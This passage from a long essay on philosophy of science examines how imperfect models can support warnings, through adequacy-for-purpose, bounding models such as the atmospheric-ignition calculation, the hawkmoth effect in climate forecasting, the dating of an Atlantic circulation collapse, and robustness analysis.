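In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) develops this idea into a theory of how to evaluate models. She argues that scientists should ask whether a model is *adequate for a purpose*, meaning that people who use it in a given way are very likely to achieve that purpose. In her example, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane, to predict whether the surge at certain places will pass a hazardous level within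 48 hours. If forecasters using the model are very likely to get this right, it is adequate for that purpose, even if it is inaccurate about other things.

She also defines a looser standard, adequacy on a single occasion, which a model can meet by luck. By this standard, the miasma theory was adequate for planning London's later sewers, though not for choosing sanitary measures in general.

Adequacy also depends on the user, the method and the circumstances. Very accurate equations may be too complicated for anyone to extract an explanation. A simplification that magnifies mistakes in the starting data can ruin a forecast, although the same model might work well with data collected differently. A large error in one part of a model may do no harm if another part reliably cancels it, so a critic who finds a large error still has to show that it affects the result people are using.

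Climate scientists have judged models by their fitness for a particular purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) discusses their decision to exclude or give less weight to some models in CMIP6, an international collection of climate models, when estimating future warming. They did not do this for some other variables.

Stark argues that if a model is used for prediction, it matters little whether it resembles reality as long as its predictions are accurate enough, but that the resemblance is generally important for explaining something or choosing a policy. The miasma theory was therefore more useful for predicting which districts cholera would strike than for deciding where their sewage should go.

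A weakness of Parker's standard is that a model's defenders can change its purpose after it fails, for example by saying that a failed forecast was meant only as a warning. They should therefore state beforehand what they will use the model for and what would count as success. This is harder when one group produces the results and another uses them. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses a case from microbiome research to argue that this separation can make adequacy a poor test of a data model. The same separation is common in public warnings, where the engineer who calculates how far a flood will spread may never meet the official who decides whether to evacuate.

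### Omissions that make no difference

Parker's definition isn't enough on its own to identify which false assumptions are harmless. The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a test in *Depth* (2008), a book about scientific explanation. He starts from a complete account of the causes of an event and removes one factor. If the rest of the account still implies the event, the factor made no difference to it. In his view, an idealisation is harmless when it distorts only factors that made no difference.

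One of Strevens's examples is Boyle's law, under which halving the volume of a gas at a constant temperature doubles its pressure. Textbooks often derive the law by assuming that gas molecules never collide with each other. In reality they collide all the time, but the collisions make no difference to the law. He thinks the false assumption can even be informative, because a reader who understands it learns that the collisions don't matter.

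Whether a factor matters depends on how precisely people describe the outcome. Air resistance affects whether the brick lands at 22 or 24 metres per second, but not whether it lands hard enough to injure someone. Warnings are usually about broad outcomes, such as whether a wall will hold or a person will be hurt, so a model can support a warning even if it omits factors that a precise forecast would need.

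Strevens wrote about explaining events whose causes scientists already understand. People trying to anticipate a harm seldom have a complete account from which to remove details, so they need another reason to think an omission is harmless, such as Bohren's comparison of two lengths for a falling object.

### Forecasts and warnings

A forecast has to match what happens to within some margin of error, but a warning only has to pick out the cases that deserve attention. Suppose that a sea wall is 3 metres high and a surge model always predicts a level 1 metre too high. The model's forecasts are poor, but a forecaster who knows about the error can issue a warning whenever the model predicts more than 4 metres, and every warning will be right.

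Parker describes a real model that Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues built to compare water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. They tested it partly in this way, by running it for past years and checking whether it correctly put the water in several important lakes above or below the levels at which serious damage begins.

Even a warning that is usually wrong can carry information. Suppose 1 per cent of the hillsides in a region will slide in a wet winter. A model gives a warning for 90 per cent of the hillsides that will slide and for 30 per cent of those that won't. For 10,000 hillsides, the numbers are as follows.

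| | Will slide | Won't slide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 2,970 | 3,060 |
| No warning | 10 | 6,930 | 6,940 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 3,060 hillsides with a warning, 90 will slide, which is about 2.9 per cent. A warning nearly triples the estimated risk, from 1 per cent to 2.9. The calculation is quicker with odds, which are 1 to 99 before the warning. A warning is three times as common on dangerous hillsides as on harmless ones, so it multiplies the odds by three, to 3 to 99. If the model gave warnings equally often for both kinds of hillside, a warning would be worthless because the odds would stay the same.

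The model's warnings help people find dangerous hillsides, even though 97 per cent of the warnings are false alarms. The model is wrong about 2,980 of the 10,000 hillsides, while a model that never gave a warning would be wrong about only 100. The second model would be far more accurate, but it couldn't help anyone find a dangerous hillside. The absence of a warning is also informative, because the risk for those hillsides falls from 1 per cent to 0.14 per cent.

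A risk of 2.9 per cent may justify sending a geologist, though it may not justify moving families out of their homes. Suppose she finds signs of instability on 90 per cent of dangerous hillsides and 5 per cent of harmless ones. Among the hillsides with a warning, she would find them on 81 of the 90 dangerous ones and about 149 of the 2,970 harmless ones. The risk on hillsides with both a warning and signs of instability would therefore be about 35 per cent. This assumes that her mistakes are independent of the model's. If both overlook the same thing, her agreement is weaker evidence of danger.

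Suppose a critic finds that the model ignores tree roots, which hold soil in place. If the figures of 90 and 30 per cent come from records of real hillsides, which had roots, they already reflect the effect of the omission. The criticism would matter if someone used the model where loggers had cleared the trees, because the old records might not apply there. It would also matter if the figures were guesses. If the critic persuaded everyone that the model warns just as often about harmless hillsides as about dangerous ones, the risk after a warning would return to 1 per cent, as the passer-by's estimate for the parcel returned to one in five.

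### Models with a known direction of error

Some models are useful because people know which way they are wrong. Such a *bounding model* gives a figure that the true value can't exceed, or one that it can't fall below. The formula that ignores air resistance, for example, gives an upper limit on landing speed. If a helmet can withstand a brick at 24 metres per second, it can withstand the real brick from that roof. The same limit applies to the sheet of paper, but it doesn't show that the paper is dangerous.

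A lower limit on the brick's landing speed is more useful for showing that the brick is dangerous. Doubling its drag coefficient from 1.28 to 2.56 certainly overstates the drag for a flat plate, and the brick still lands at about 20 metres per second. In general, a model that understates a danger can justify alarm. A critic who says that a model exaggerates the danger has refuted its alarming results but made its reassuring results more convincing.

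Physicists used an exaggerated model to examine whether a nuclear bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. The fear was that the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy released would make more nuclei fuse until the reaction spread around the world. Hans Bethe recalls in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he looked at the problem during the war and found the reaction incredibly unlikely. In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a report at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs.

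They compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of hot air with the energy the region would lose, mainly as radiation from fast electrons. A reaction can spread only if the gain is at least as large as the loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the authors chose to exaggerate the danger wherever they were uncertain. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that every collision between nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction. They also assumed that all the energy stayed where the reaction produced it, although in reality some would escape.

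The radiation losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. If G is the energy gained and L is the energy lost, the argument has the form

true G ≤ assumed G < assumed L ≤ true L.

More accurate figures would therefore only widen the gap, provided that the authors were right about the direction of every error. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the one result that worried them, a fall in the ratio of losses to gains to about 1.6 as the starting temperature rose. At that point, the true gain would have to be 60 per cent larger than their exaggerated figure to match the loss.

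They also thought that only bombs with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then planned, could heat enough air, according to a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Even then, collisions between electrons and light would drain away more energy.

A bounding argument can fail if it overlooks something that increases the risk. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" considers one such possibility, that an explosion over the sea could raise clouds of steam and fill the air with hydrogen nuclei, and concludes that these would add little energy. But it concedes that the atmosphere might conceivably burn in some more complicated way, and it calls for more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. The bound also applied only to unlimited burning, and the paper notes that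 even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres could be catastrophic through shock and radioactive contamination. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory in California, did a fuller calculation and concluded that no explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans.

People did misjudge the direction in an earlier dispute about chain reactions. *Don't Worry*, a blog post, recounts a 1940 *Scientific American* article about whether experiments with uranium could blow up New York. French physicists had split uranium atoms in a large mass of uranium under water. The neutrons released moved too fast to split many more atoms, so the reaction died away. The experimenters warned that this result might hold only under their conditions, but the article reported that most scientists thought it very likely held in general.

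The readers had a correct result for one arrangement of uranium and took it for an upper limit on all arrangements. But engineers produced much stronger reactions by slowing the neutrons down in reactors and by building bombs from isotopes that fast neutrons split readily. This mistake is easy to miss, because people who think they have proved something safe have little reason to keep checking. The opposite mistake, taking an exaggerated figure for a lower limit, leads to needless precautions.

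### The rocket and the Moon

A model can also be useful for testing an argument even if it doesn't predict well. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson illustrate this in *Extinction Risks from AI* with a story about a rocket. Alice has built a rocket that can't steer, and she points it at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob gives a reason why it will miss.

1. The rocket is pointing directly at the Moon at launch.
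2. The Moon will move away from where it was at launch.
3. The rocket isn't fast enough to get there before this happens.

Alice and Bob don't know the mathematics needed to predict exactly what the rocket will do, so they decide to test Bob's argument instead, which requires much less. A model for this purpose has to represent the rocket's direction, the Moon's movement and the journey time, but it can leave out nearly everything else. *Which Model Properties are Necessary for Evaluating an Argument?* (VojtaKovarik and Mattsson, 2024) offers a flat drawing in which the Moon travels in a straight line and there is no gravity.

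Real figures show how well such a crude model can do. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away and moves at about 1 kilometre per second. A rocket travelling at a steady 11 kilometres per second needs nearly ten hours to cover the distance, and by then the Moon has moved about 35,000 kilometres, or ten times its own width. To hit any part of the Moon, the rocket would have to go about twenty times as fast. The Earth's gravity, which the model leaves out, would only slow the rocket and give the Moon more time to move. The Moon's gravity would be far too weak to make up for a miss of that size.

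If the model had a stationary Moon, every rocket that started in the right direction would hit it. Alice couldn't fairly use this as evidence against Bob, because the model would leave out the movement his argument depends on. Making the model more accurate in other ways, such as by adding the Earth's atmosphere or the exact mass of the fuel, wouldn't fix this.

The list of required features can be used to rule a model out, but not to show that it is good enough. Kovarik and colleagues describe a model that has the right direction, a moving Moon and a travel time, but treats the Moon as a point. It can't settle the argument, because whether the rocket hits depends on the Moon's width. They add that the modeller must have tried to match reality. Someone who makes up a speed for the Moon includes its movement but learns nothing about the rocket.

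The official statistics on cholera had the same kind of gap as the model with the stationary Moon. Nobody could use them to test John Snow's argument until William Farr added data on the water supply.

Testing one argument doesn't settle whether the rocket will land. The rocket may still explode on the launch pad even if Bob's argument fails. If his argument succeeds, the rocket could in principle still land because of something neither of them has thought of, but Alice has lost her reason for expecting it to and would need a new one before putting anyone on board.

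### Dangers that nobody has observed

A common objection to judging models by their fitness for a purpose is that nobody can check whether a model is adequate for an event that has never happened. The figures for the hillsides could come from past landslides, but there are no records of an atmosphere igniting. Parker accepts that direct tests are often undesirable or impossible. For example, directly testing a model of where radioactive material would go after a breach at a nuclear reactor would require a breach.

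A model's past success may also be weak evidence. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has studied insurers' models, warns in *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2015) that a successful career in predicting risk may be only luck in avoiding rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of a decade without one is about 90 per cent. If the yearly chance is 5 per cent, the chance of a decade without one is still about 60 per cent. Such a decade therefore does little to show which of two models with these estimates is right. The handbook chapter *Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2024) likewise lists limited observations of the system being modelled among the main obstacles to judging a model.

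But some of the relevant evidence doesn't require a disaster. A model's rate of false alarms depends only on harmless cases, which are usually plentiful. If the landslide model gives a warning for 30 per cent of harmless hillsides, a warning can raise a 1 per cent risk to at most 3.3 per cent, even if the model never misses a slide. Anyone could work out this limit before any hillside had slid. But we can't measure the false alarm rate this way for something like the first test of an atomic bomb, which has no long run of similar harmless cases before it.

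Scientists can also test a model indirectly. For the reactor, Parker suggests checking how well the model predicts the spread of other materials in other places, though this evidence is weaker if those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills. Scientists can also test parts of the model separately or examine how it was built. For example, they can tell in advance that a climate model whose ocean has no currents is inadequate for predicting how currents will change. Haasnoot and colleagues couldn't observe the delta's future, but they altered the dikes in their model and asked experts and local interest groups whether the resulting changes in flood damage were plausible. This is a weaker test than comparison with real floods, because the experts may share the modellers' mistakes.

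The philosopher Joel Katzav doubts that such checks can show that climate models are adequate for predicting long-term change within stated margins of error. He proposes asking instead whether the models' results are real possibilities, roughly, outcomes that we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that identifying real possibilities is itself a purpose for which a model can be adequate, and an easier one to achieve. In the reactor case, scientists who couldn't defend a prediction of how much radioactive material would fall on each town might still be able to say which towns it could reach.

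## How small errors in a model's equations can ruin its forecasts

Leaving air resistance out of the calculation for a falling brick changes the calculated landing speed by about 10 per cent, and the error has little time to grow before the brick hits the ground. In other systems, each day's error feeds into the next day's calculation, and a model that is almost exactly right can soon give useless forecasts. This is the strongest technical objection to the idea that a model can be trusted because it is close to the truth.

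Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that even a nonlinear model very close to the truth can give forecasts far from what happens. They call the opposite belief, that a close enough model will give close enough forecasts, the closeness-to-goodness link. In a nonlinear model, effects aren't proportional to their causes. Most models of weather, climate and animal populations are nonlinear.

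### The pond

Nonlinear systems can be sensitive to their starting conditions and to the form of their equations. In a *chaotic* system, a tiny difference in the starting conditions grows until it dominates the outcome. This is popularly called the butterfly effect. Weather forecasters cope with it by running a model many times from slightly different starting points. If it rains in 30 per cent of the runs in this *ensemble*, they give a 30 per cent chance of rain. Leonard Smith, one of the paper's four authors, and his colleagues call sensitivity to the form of the equations the *hawkmoth effect*, after an insect better camouflaged than a butterfly.

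They explain the difference with a story about a demon who knows everything and has two apprentices. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equations but can't measure the starting conditions exactly. The Freshman can't either, and his equations are slightly wrong. The demon asks them to forecast the number of fish in a pond. If r is the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold, and q stands for r(1 − r), the two laws for the following week are

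Freshman: next r = 4q

Truth: next r = 3.92q + 0.32q².

The Freshman has made a structural error, because his equation has no q² term and replacing the 4 with another number would not make up for it. But the error is small. From the same starting value, the two laws' predictions for one week later never differ by more than 0.005, or half a per cent of the pond's capacity.

The table applies both laws to a pond that starts 30 per cent full. The middle column shows what the Freshman's law gives if he measures the starting value slightly wrong.

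| Week | Freshman's law from 30.0% | Freshman's law from 30.1% | True law from 30.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 54.0 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 32.1 | 25.8 | 34.6 |
| 8 | 44.8 | 71.9 | 34.5 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 62.0 | 34.7 |

The first two columns differ because of the butterfly effect. The first and last have the same starting value but follow different laws, so they differ because of the hawkmoth effect. The Freshman expects the pond to be almost empty by week 10, but it is actually a third full. Measuring the fish perfectly at the start wouldn't have helped him, because his equation was wrong.

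The timing makes sense because the Freshman's law doubles small gaps every week on average. After eight doublings, a gap of 0.005 would be larger than the difference between an empty pond and a full one.

### Misleading probabilities

Like a weather forecaster, the Freshman predicts probabilities rather than an exact number. He uses an ensemble of 1,024 runs, each with a starting value close to his measurement. Frigg and colleagues divided the range from empty to full into 32 equal bins and counted how many runs fell into each bin under each law. After two and four weeks, the two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, so the Freshman was confident of the wrong outcomes and nearly ruled out what would actually happen.

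The forecaster's ensemble allows for errors in the starting value but not for the new error his law adds each week. Chaos alone would eventually make his forecast uninformative by spreading it across the whole pond, and he would see that happening. The error in his law instead leaves the forecast confident but in the wrong place, with no such sign to alert him.

To check that they hadn't picked an unlucky start, the researchers repeated the calculation with 2,048 randomly chosen ones. They measured the mismatch at week 8 by relative entropy, which is the average, weighted by the Freshman's own probabilities, of

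ln(Freshman's probability ÷ true probability).

Relative entropy, which measures how far the Freshman's forecast is from the Senior's, is zero when the two are identical. It was 7 or more in almost half of the cases, and in those the Freshman typically gave the outcomes he expected over 1,000 times their true probability. His forecasts were close to the Senior's in only about a quarter of cases. He can't use only the good forecasts, because without the true law he can't tell which they are.

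He might still hope to rely on his four-week forecasts, which look about right. In the story he opens a casino and takes bets on which bin the fish population will fall into after four weeks. He sets the odds at one divided by his probability, so an outcome he considers 10 per cent likely pays £10 for a £1 stake. Nine gamblers who know nothing about fish arrive with £1,000 each. One always bets a tenth of his money on outcomes with odds in a certain range, another does the same for the next range, and so on.

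After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine bettors had at least ten times the money they started with, and two were broke. The researchers then gave the casino £1 million and played the game from each of the 2,048 starting points. The casino went broke within a few rounds in most of these games, and after 40 rounds in the longest one.

Small errors cost the Freshman so much because he offers long odds on unlikely outcomes. Suppose he gives an outcome a 1 per cent chance and its true chance is 5 per cent. He pays £100 for each winning pound, so he loses £4 on average for every pound staked. If he overestimates the chance instead, he makes a profit on average, but it can never exceed the stakes. An insurer who underestimates the chance of a rare flood has the same problem.

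The authors tentatively suggest that forecasters stop quoting very small probabilities. If the Freshman treats every outcome as at least 20 per cent likely, he never pays out more than £5 on a £1 bet, and none of the nine gamblers can beat him. With a floor of 5 per cent, two of them still win. These numbers aren't probabilities, since he might quote 95 per cent for an event happening and 20 per cent for it not happening. The authors also admit that they leave open how anyone should use such numbers to make decisions.

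A more orthodox remedy would be to assign a probability to every possible model and average their forecasts. Frigg and colleagues reply that nobody knows how to define all possible models or how to assign them probabilities without being arbitrary. In practice, people average only the models they have, which may all be wrong.

The casino example shows that small errors in a model's equations can make a low estimate of a danger as unreliable as a high one. A critic who cites the hawkmoth effect to dismiss a predicted disaster therefore can't rely on a similar model that gives the disaster a 1 per cent chance.

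### From the pond to the climate

The pond example shows only that the closeness-to-goodness link can fail. To argue that it fails widely, Frigg and colleagues use the mathematical concept of structural stability. A system is *structurally stable* if any small enough change in its equations leaves its overall pattern of behaviour the same. *Climate modelling and structural stability* (Lam, 2021) sets out their argument in three steps, roughly as follows.

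1. Climate models have structural errors.
2. Structural stability isn't the general rule for systems with more than two dimensions, so we shouldn't expect climate models to have it.
3. When a model has structural errors and isn't stable, some of its predictions can be misleading and useless for decisions.

Nobody disputes the first step. The second step relies on a theorem that Stephen Smale proved in 1966, which implies that some systems have no structurally stable system near them. Lam points out that the theorem doesn't prevent particular classes of climate models from being stable. Frigg and colleagues concede that they have no rigorous proof that forecasts from slightly different equations must diverge in an unstable system. They consider this plausible and want to shift the burden of proof, so that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction has to argue that it is stable.

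In climate science, they mainly criticize UKCP09, a set of official projections for the United Kingdom. It gave probabilities in fine geographical detail up to the 2090s for things such as the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. They think the hawkmoth effect is a serious problem for any rational use of these figures. But they add that the effect casts no doubt on the reality or risks of human-caused climate change, because the evidence for those comes from basic physics and observation. They also think imperfect models can give real insight into how things work.

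### The replies

Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, distinguish two readings of this argument. Read narrowly, it threatens only projects that promise fine detail decades ahead, as UKCP09 did, while on a broad reading it threatens nearly all quantitative climate projection. They regard the step from the pond to the climate as an argument by analogy and think differences between the two cases weaken it. According to a review of Winsberg's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he also considers most climate science immune to worries about the butterfly effect.

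In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg accept that an error in the equations sometimes ruins a forecast faster than chaos does, but they argue that the pond example doesn't show how common such cases are. They want separate evidence for each model. They also object to judging how close two models are by the largest difference after one step, because that measure ignores how long a step is. A watch that gains five seconds per step is excellent if a step is a month but useless if it is a minute. In the pond example, a step is a whole generation of fish, and the population can fall from 99 per cent of capacity to 2 per cent in one step.

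They also object that structural stability is the wrong property to look for. Chaos comes with a rate at which errors grow, but a lack of structural stability implies nothing about how large the errors will be or how soon they will appear. A frictionless pendulum, for example, is structurally unstable because even the slightest friction would bring it to rest instead of letting it swing for ever. But if friction reduces each swing by 0.1 per cent, the frictionless model overstates the tenth swing by only 1 per cent and doesn't fail badly until hundreds of swings later.

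Lam thinks instability can ruin a prediction, though he grants that it doesn't always. If the model settles into one kind of behaviour and the real system into another, the prediction may be wrong in a way that matters, however quickly or slowly they diverge. He accepts that the time scale is an open question. One clue he mentions comes from projections of surface temperature averaged over a decade. Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton found that for more distant decades, differences between models tend to contribute more of the uncertainty than natural variation does.

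In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reply that the criticisms fail. They restate their claim as a conditional: if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how well the model can produce probabilities fit for decisions. In an abstract for a talk at the LSE (2018), Smith's side made a stronger claim about actual forecasting, that structural error made probability forecasts of physical phenomena misleading well before chaos could make them uninformative.

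Both sides accept that a small structural error can ruin a forecast but doesn't always do so. They disagree about what to assume when nobody has checked the model. Frigg and Smith would presume that a nonlinear model is fragile, while Winsberg and his co-authors would presume nothing until they had examined the particular model. The second policy seems better for warnings, because presuming fragility would discredit every nonlinear model equally and wouldn't help anyone choose between them. But it requires the people issuing a warning to check their model, for example by altering its equations slightly and seeing whether the predicted danger disappears.

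### Long-run averages

The two sides also disagree about whether small errors in a model's equations ruin forecasts of averages as easily as they ruin detailed forecasts. Nobody can forecast the weather in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January, because London gets more sunlight in July. Climate projections are mostly about averages of this kind, which is a large part of why the replies to Frigg and colleagues are persuasive.

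The pond example gives the critics some support. When Frigg and colleagues ran the two laws for 16 and 32 weeks, the forecasts began to resemble each other again, as both approached the same long-run share of weeks at each population level. Under the Freshman's law, the pond is less than 10 per cent full in about one week in five. He would be right to warn that the population will crash often, even though he can't say in which weeks.

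Frigg and colleagues warn against assuming that similar equations have similar long-run patterns, because they see no reason why this should always be true. They add that the climate has no fixed long-run pattern to converge on, because the conditions that drive it keep changing. So we also need a reason to expect agreement about averages, such as the argument about sunlight in July.

Long-run averages are most sensitive to errors in a model's equations near a *tipping point*, a threshold beyond which a system moves to a different state. The old state no longer exists past the threshold, so a small error that puts the model on the wrong side can change the average completely. Lam notes that the mathematics of stability is central to understanding tipping points.

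### A date for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far north the water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. The circulation helps keep northern Europe mild, and its collapse would also shift rainfall in the tropics. In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel showed with a very simple model why it might have a tipping point. The water sinks partly because it is salty, and the circulation brings the salt. If rain or melting ice dilutes the northern water, the flow weakens and brings less salt, which weakens the flow further.

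In 2023 Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen put a date on the collapse in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*. They used a standard equation for a system approaching a tipping point:

dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ)dt + σdB.

X is the strength of the circulation, A and m are constants, and σdB stands for random disturbances. The quantity λ measures how close the system is to tipping. While λ is negative, the circulation has a steady state at X = m + √(−λ/A) and returns to it after a small disturbance. When λ reaches zero, the steady state vanishes and X declines. For instance, if A is 1, the steady state exists when λ is −0.01 but not when it is +0.01.

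Nobody can measure λ directly, but it affects how the circulation fluctuates. In this equation, the rate of recovery from a small disturbance is 2√(−Aλ). As λ approaches zero, recovery slows and the fluctuations become larger and last longer. The Ditlevsens looked for these changes in a long record and estimated when λ would reach zero if it kept rising at a constant rate.

"Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation" (2023) estimated that the circulation would collapse in 2057, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2025 to 2095. Continuous direct measurements of the circulation across the Atlantic began only in 2004, so the paper used sea-surface temperatures since 1870 as a substitute. It subtracted twice the global average from the temperature of a region south of Greenland to remove the effect of global warming.

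A date obtained in this way is very sensitive to the data, and a difference of about 20 per cent in one estimate of the recovery rate can triple the predicted wait. Suppose the rate falls from 2.0 to 1.41 in 50 years. Its square, which is proportional to −λ, falls from 4 to 2, so a straight line through those two values reaches zero after another 50 years. If the rate had fallen only to 1.73, its square would be 3 and the line would take another 150 years to reach zero.

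Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues examined the method in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024). They questioned whether past trends will continue in the same form and whether temperatures in one region represent the whole circulation. They also pointed out that data sets differ in how they fill the large gaps in early temperature records, which can affect the fluctuations the method relies on. When they repeated the estimate with other temperature indicators and data sets, the dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

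The original 70-year interval covered uncertainty about the numbers in the equation, but it was valid only if the equation was right and the temperatures were a good substitute for the circulation. Like the Freshman's ensemble, it left out structural error. The comparison isn't exact, because much of the wider range comes from the data rather than the equations. But both forecasters were far too confident because they considered only some of the ways they could be wrong.

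### Whether the concern depends on the date

Ben-Yami and colleagues argued that even if a tipping point is approaching, the historical data can't be used to predict when it will arrive. In Pollock's terms, this undercuts the date of 2057 but doesn't show that the circulation is safe. The year 8065 shows how little the method can establish about timing, so it is no reason to think that people have six thousand years to prepare.

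The remaining evidence didn't depend on the date. Oceanographers understood Stommel's salt feedback, a physical mechanism, long before anyone tried to date a collapse. Records from ice and ocean sediments show abrupt climate changes during the last ice age, and many researchers link these to changes in the circulation. Detailed climate models are also relevant, though Nabergall and colleagues note that they give conflicting results about a collapse.

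Work published in 2025 didn't settle the matter. Jonathan Baker and colleagues, in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under extreme climate forcings*, examined 34 climate models under extreme increases in greenhouse gases or fresh water. The Atlantic circulation weakened but survived in all of them, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. Jens Terhaar and colleagues estimated the circulation's past strength from the exchange of heat between sea and air, and found no decline from the 1960s to 2017. They also found that sea-surface temperature doesn't reliably indicate the circulation's strength, which further weakens the case for a collapse around 2057.

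Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined model runs that continued after 2100. The northern part of the circulation shut down in 70 per cent of the runs with high emissions, 37 per cent with intermediate emissions and 25 per cent with low emissions. These are shares of a small collection of runs, not probabilities for the real ocean. They are compatible with Baker's result, since a weak circulation can survive after the northern part has stopped. But they make it hard to dismiss a shutdown as a product of the Ditlevsens' equation, because these models represent the ocean and atmosphere in far more detail than the equation does.

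Models in which the circulation keeps going deserve the same scrutiny. Oceanographers have long suspected that many climate models misrepresent how fresh water moves through the South Atlantic, which could make the simulated circulation too stable. If so, a small structural error could prevent these models from showing a tipping point that exists in the real ocean.

Losing the date matters most to people who have to plan by it. A port authority that meant to finish its defences by 2057 no longer has a reason for choosing that year. Researchers deciding whether to keep measuring the circulation are much less affected, since not knowing the date is a reason to keep measuring. Niklas Boers, one of Ben-Yami's co-authors, had reported in 2021 that several indicators of the circulation showed signs of declining stability, so he could reject the date and still take the danger seriously.

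## Whether a warning survives when its false assumptions are changed

Modellers who have only false models can still test a warning by changing the false assumptions and checking whether the models still predict the danger. If the warning disappears when they add air, wind or an ocean, it probably came from leaving that thing out, but if it survives several such changes, the omissions are less likely to be responsible. Philosophers call this method *robustness analysis*, and a conclusion is *robust* if it holds across models that make different false assumptions.

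### Independent lies

The ecologist Richard Levins proposed the method because he could see no way to build a complete model. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins 1966) estimates that a faithful model of evolving, interacting species would need about a hundred equations. Some of the quantities would each take a lifetime to measure, and nobody would understand the answer. Ecologists therefore have to simplify, and they often can't tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplification.

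Levins suggested studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but use different simplifications. If the models agree, the result depends relatively little on the details of any one of them.

Levins's main example was the claim that species in an unpredictable environment evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions. His first model had two habitats and gave every type of organism a tolerance curve of the same shape. The second had a continuous range of environments and let the shape vary. Both models ignored genetics, so he checked a third that included a gene with two variants, and it gave the same result.

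He contrasted this with a fragile result, that populations that can grow faster are smaller on average. This result follows from a standard growth equation, but adding a steady loss to predators can reverse it. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), where K is the number the habitat can support, r is the growth rate and p is the rate of loss. If K is 1,000 and p is 10 per cent a year, a population with a growth rate of 20 per cent settles at 500 and one with a growth rate of 40 per cent settles at 750.

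### Weisberg's four steps

The philosopher Michael Weisberg turned Levins's idea into a procedure in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). The modeller first compares a group of models to see whether they share a result, then looks for a common structure that produces it. Next, the modeller says what that structure stands for in the world and claims that, other things being equal, the result will follow if the structure is present. Finally, the modeller changes the models further to find out when this claim fails.

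Weisberg's example comes from the mathematician Vito Volterra, and it happens to be a warning. A pesticide that kills both a pest and its predator can shift the balance in the pest's favour. In the simplest model, N pests and L ladybirds change at the rates

dN/dt = rN − aNL

dL/dt = abNL − mL,

where r is the pests' growth rate, m is the ladybirds' death rate, a measures how readily ladybirds catch pests and b is the number of new ladybirds per pest eaten. The populations are steady when L = r/a and N = m/(ab). The number of pests therefore depends on how fast the ladybirds die, and a spray that raises m leaves more pests.

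The table shows the steady numbers before and after spraying in this model and in two variants. In one variant the pests' food supply is limited, and in the other ladybirds die faster when crowded. The starting rates, r = 0.5 and m = 0.2 a week, are invented, and the spray adds 0.1 a week to each species' death rate.

| Model | Pests | Ladybirds | Pests per ladybird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 1,000 → 1,500 | 50 → 40 | 20 → 38 |
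| Limited food for pests | 1,000 → 1,500 | 40 → 25 | 25 → 60 |
| Crowded ladybirds | 6,000 → 5,500 | 50 → 40 | 120 → 138 |

In the first two models, spraying leaves more pests and also more pests per ladybird. In the third, only the weaker claim, that it leaves more pests per ladybird, still holds. A farmer who had seen only the first two models would have trusted both claims equally.

Evidence from orchards shows that the danger is also real. In the 1940s, citrus growers in California began using DDT, which killed an imported ladybird species that had kept a scale insect in check for decades, and the scale insect came back. The models explain how such a resurgence could happen and which further details would prevent it.

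### Orzack and Sober's objection

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober criticized the method in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993). Levins's *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) restates their argument as three cases.

1. If we know that one of the models is true, and all of them imply a result, the result is true.
2. If we know that all the models are false, their agreement doesn't make the result true.
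3. If we don't know whether any of them is true, the result remains unproven.

Nearly all models of real systems fall under the second case. According to the abstract of *Robustness Analysis*, Orzack and Sober also complained that the method is presented as a way to confirm results without any observation.

The sheet of paper from the first section shows why they are right about the logic. Someone could build three versions of the falling-body formula, one correcting for the weakening of gravity with height, one for the Earth's rotation and one for relativity. All three would predict that the paper lands at about 24 metres per second, and all three would be wrong because they leave out air resistance.

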